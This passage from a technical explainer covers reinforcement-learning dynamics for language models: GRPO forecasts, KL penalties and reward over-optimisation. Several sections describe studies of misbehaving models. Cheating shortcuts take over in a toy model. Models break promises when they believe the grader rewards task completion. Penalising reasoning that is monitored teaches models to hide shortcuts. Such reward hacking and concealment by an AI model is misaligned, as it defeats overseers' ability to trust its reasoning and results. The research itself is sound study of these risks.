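The covariance rule also assumes a small step, on-policy completions, and enough of them to estimate the covariance well. With several prompts, the covariance should be computed within each prompt and then averaged. A trait that is common on easy prompts and rare on hard ones correlates with high reward in the pooled data, but if it is uncorrelated with reward within every prompt, the rule predicts no change in its rate.

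### Forecasts from the starting model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use of such a rule. While training Beam's conversational behaviour with GRPO, the company forecast how common a behaviour would become from measurements made before the first update. If p is the rate of the behaviour and L its log odds, the forecast is:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,\kappa\eta\, g\, p\,(1-p)$$

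Here g is the number of standard deviations by which the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives in the same group, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Reflection AI measured g and the starting rate on a few dozen groups, fitted κη on one run, and used that value for all the others.

Under the covariance rule, the log odds would grow at a constant rate, without the factor p(1 − p). The factor arises because a softmax policy rarely samples a rare behaviour and so rarely strengthens it. With a reward gap of 0.2 and steps of size 1, a trait takes about 23 steps to rise from 1 to 50 percent under the covariance rule, and about 46 steps if it starts at 0.01 percent. With a softmax policy that has one logit for the trait and one for its absence, it takes about 270 steps from 1 percent and about 25,000 from 0.01 percent.

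A similar equation predicts that the reward itself rises in proportion to its standard deviation within groups. Over 318 runs, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink when the reward function changed, and Reflection AI used it to design rewards that discouraged heavy templates and unnecessary formatting. This is strong evidence that starting rates and reward gaps govern GRPO training in one company's pipeline. In plain REINFORCE, g would be the raw difference in reward, but Reflection AI doesn't report testing that version.

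How much a reward strengthens a behaviour depends on how often the model already does it, so Reflection AI had to teach Beam to decline questions before it could reward declining. Its reward for factual questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than half the time. But the initial policy almost never declined, so Reflection AI first finetuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the answers were refusals to guess. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41 percent of the test questions that it declined at low effort. Afterwards, it did so for 12 percent.

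*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds a threshold for learning new behaviours in a small simulated world, using GRPO mostly without a reference model. Whether the policy learns a new action depends on how many groups are likely to contain a success that used it. Training strengthens existing behaviours when this number is well below the threshold. When it is well above, the policy adopts the new action and also applies it to situations governed by different rules. Near the threshold the outcome depends on chance, so a single run can be misleading.

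A trait can grow on some prompts and shrink on others, because the sign of the covariance can differ between prompts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, and that choosing among strategies can contribute more than improving them.

### Behaviours that earn the same reward

If two behaviours earn the same reward, the covariance rule leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A softmax policy trained with REINFORCE doesn't. For behaviours a and b with the same reward r, the expected update changes the log of their ratio at a rate of:

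$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (p_a - p_b)\,(r - \bar r)$$

As long as two behaviours both earn more than the average reward, the more common one increases its lead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* demonstrates this effect with three possible actions and the RLOO update. When two equally good actions start out equally likely, the first few samples tend to determine which one becomes dominant, so different runs end up favouring different actions. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce this variation between runs.

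Geodesic also simulates a shortcut, where cheating always earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the policy can solve only 80 percent of the problems. At the start, nearly all attempts fail and the mean reward is close to zero, so training initially strengthens honest attempts more than cheating if cheating is less than 80 percent as common. Once honest attempts dominate, the mean reward approaches 0.8. Honest attempts then have an advantage of almost zero, while cheating still has an advantage of 0.2, so cheating takes over with enough further training. Starting from a policy that favours honest attempts can delay this but not prevent it.

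The same argument applies to motives. A policy might write working code to help the user or to satisfy the grader, and the same code earns the same reward either way. In Geodesic's model, the motive that is more common at the start becomes dominant. The training curves look identical for both motives, and behaviour differs only in situations unlike the training tasks. Geodesic presents these results as intuitions to test on language models and notes that they depend on the softmax parameterisation.

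### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A policy is reward-seeking if it represents the process that grades it and chooses its outputs based on what it predicts that process will reward. A policy can earn high rewards without doing so, for example by learning a separate good habit for each kind of task.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, examines when reward-seeking would beat such habits. It divides completions into reward-seeking and ordinary ones, and assigns each kind a separate skill level on every task. Skills improve with practice, and progress on one task partly transfers to similar tasks. If reward-seeking has a higher average skill than the habits and transfers at least as well, a greater variety of tasks favours reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant.

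Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided evenly among kinds of task. With 10 kinds, each task-specific habit gets 100 updates, and with 100 kinds it gets only 10. A strategy that works on every task can gain from all 1,000 in either case, so its relative advantage grows with the number of kinds. *Physics of RL* lists the unrealistic assumptions in its model, including that a reward-seeking policy cannot use skill learned without reward-seeking. One reader objected that the model also leaves out the effort a strategy takes, and that thinking about the grader adds little if the policy still has to learn each task.

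A behaviour rewarded in one task can transfer to others. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks with a simulated user who sometimes withheld information, so that asking questions earned more reward. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties to the reward in those conversations.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) formalises these ideas in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which splits the change in a trait's rate into separate, measurable training pressures. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Measured pressures are a better basis than assumed ones for judging claims such as the toy model's hypothesis about varied training. But even if the framework correctly accounts for the traits in those tests, that doesn't establish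 that reward-seeking will give an advantage in a particular developer's tasks.

### Models that side with their grader

A reward-seeking policy and a well-intentioned one can behave identically in training, so a test has to separate what the grader rewards from what other people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing the model's beliefs. They finetuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

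The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of the run | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy that believed in a grader who rewarded honesty broke the fewest promises, so further training had made the model's honesty depend on what it thought the grader wanted, rather than simply making it less honest. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preferences about matters such as quotation marks also shifted toward the grader's as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

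Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift toward the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so rewarded cheating can strengthen a more general tendency. The o3 result comes from one run. OpenAI has not published the algorithm, so the result is evidence about reinforcement learning in general, not REINFORCE specifically.

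The effect may also be limited to some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and o3 probably had much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every run with checkable rewards produces a reward-seeker.

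### When the measurement becomes part of the reward

Developers often look for shortcuts by reading the model's written reasoning. If the reward penalizes shortcuts that appear there, the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

This follows from the covariance rule. A shortcut that the model mentions gets a lower reward than the same shortcut taken silently, so the penalty makes the model less likely to mention it. The argument holds for any method that strengthens high-reward completions. A developer who rewards clean-looking reasoning can no longer use that reasoning as an independent check on the policy.

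### Traits that never appear in the text

The same weights produce every completion, so a reward can also change a trait that none of the training completions show. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion weights, to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The reward was the log probability that another language model, the judge, gave to the list. Kim and Choi had instructed or finetuned the judge to prefer one animal. The trained models never received the judge's instructions or anything the judge wrote.

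The experiments used GRPO with groups of eight and a KL penalty toward the starting policy. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the animal from everything else the training changed. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's animal after 80 updates. Six of the 17 involved only numbers.

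Kim and Choi trace the effect to first order. If A(c) is the advantage of completion c and B the student's preference for one animal over the other, one update changes B approximately in proportion to:

$$\sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

Here k(c) is how much the log-probability of c rises when the weights move in the direction that strengthens the preference for the animal. The preference spreads if the judge tends to favour completions with a high k. In the syllable lists, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

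The effect is small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7 percent, and the students' sampled answers usually stayed the same. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence for the mechanism. They detected no transfer from judges based on the other family of models, because those judges preferred different lists. In further experiments, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers did make the students' answers ruder, harsher or more persuasive.

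The formula applies beyond GRPO, because any method that multiplies advantages by scores has the same first-order effect. Plain REINFORCE should therefore pass on traits in the same way, but Kim and Choi did not test this.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model's errors also behave like a trait. Write the reward as r = q + e, where q is the true quality of a completion and e is the error. By the covariance rule, an update changes the average quality by:

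$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \eta\left[\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q, e)\right]$$

Early in training, completions differ a lot in quality and the first term dominates. As the policy stops writing bad answers, Var(q) shrinks and errors account for more of the remaining variation in reward. If some errors inflate the reward for worse answers, as when a reward model overrates repetition, the covariance between quality and error is negative. Once its magnitude exceeds Var(q), quality falls while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

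Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using PPO. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed a curve of the form:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to zero at about 148. Larger reward models allowed the policy to gain more before quality declined.

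Such a curve is hard to observe because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks, on answers from the latest version of Beam. People cared most about thorough coverage of the question in the early versions, and more about focus as the model improved. A reward model trained once, on early answers, would have kept rewarding additional coverage after people had stopped wanting it.

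Programs that check answers have errors too. Reflection AI used short Python functions to check whether answers followed some formatting instructions. It found that, with this check alone, the policy followed these instructions literally without doing what the user had asked. Reflection AI then gave a reward only if a judge also confirmed that the answer addressed the request.

### What the KL penalty holds back

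A KL penalty in the reward limits how far any trait can spread. The best policy under the penalty has the same exponential form as in the derivation by Yao, Chen and colleagues, with the reference model in place of the current policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If all completions with a trait earn Δ more than all those without it, the trait's log odds can rise by at most Δ/β above the reference model's. For a reward gap of 0.2, the final rates are:

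| Strength β | Trait starts at 50% | Trait starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 36% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The penalty limits useful traits as well as harmful ones. It works best against rare tricks that raise the reward only slightly, and does little against a trick that raises it a lot. It also counters the rich-get-richer effect, because completions with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

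In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not raise the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was much like that of ending the run early, though they cautioned that this result could depend on the settings. A penalty is still convenient because the developer doesn't have to know when to stop training, but it can't correct flaws in the reward.

Many recipes for training on checkable rewards omit the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that a rule-based reward stays accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike its training data. Long reasoning may also require the policy to move far from its starting point. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens, it adds up to 100, and a penalty with a β of 0.05 subtracts 5 from a reward of at most 1.

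These are good reasons if the program is accurate. If it has a loophole, only the rate at which the unpenalized policy finds successful examples slows its drift toward the loophole. Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee that training will avoid this problem, since Kim and Choi's students acquired their judges' preferences despite the penalty.

### What a critic would change

Over-optimisation and the incentive to hide shortcuts come from the reward, so they will occur with any method that raises it effectively. Traits spread through shared weights because of gradient training, and the rich-get-richer effect comes from how a softmax policy learns. A critic used only as a baseline removes none of these effects, because it leaves the average update unchanged.

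A critic can reduce the effect of chance on which behaviours are strengthened. Suppose that half of all completions have a trait unrelated to the reward, and that half of those with the trait and half of those without it earn 1, while the rest earn 0. With 128 completions per update, the sample covariance between trait and reward typically differs from its true value of zero by about 0.022, so a step of size 1 moves the trait's rate by about 2 percentage points in a random direction. A baseline that predicts the rewards better reduces these random movements. Without a critic, the model is therefore somewhat more likely to pick up a habit by chance early in training, but a larger batch also reduces that risk.

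A critic can also introduce unintended behaviour. If it has learned to predict success after a confident phrase, and λ is below 1, the phrase gets a positive advantage even in attempts that fail. REINFORCE avoids this error because it has no critic. GRPO introduces a different error by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward, including those caused by a judge's slight and irrelevant preferences. Reflection AI and Kim and Choi used GRPO throughout, so their measurements can't show how large either effect is compared with plain REINFORCE.
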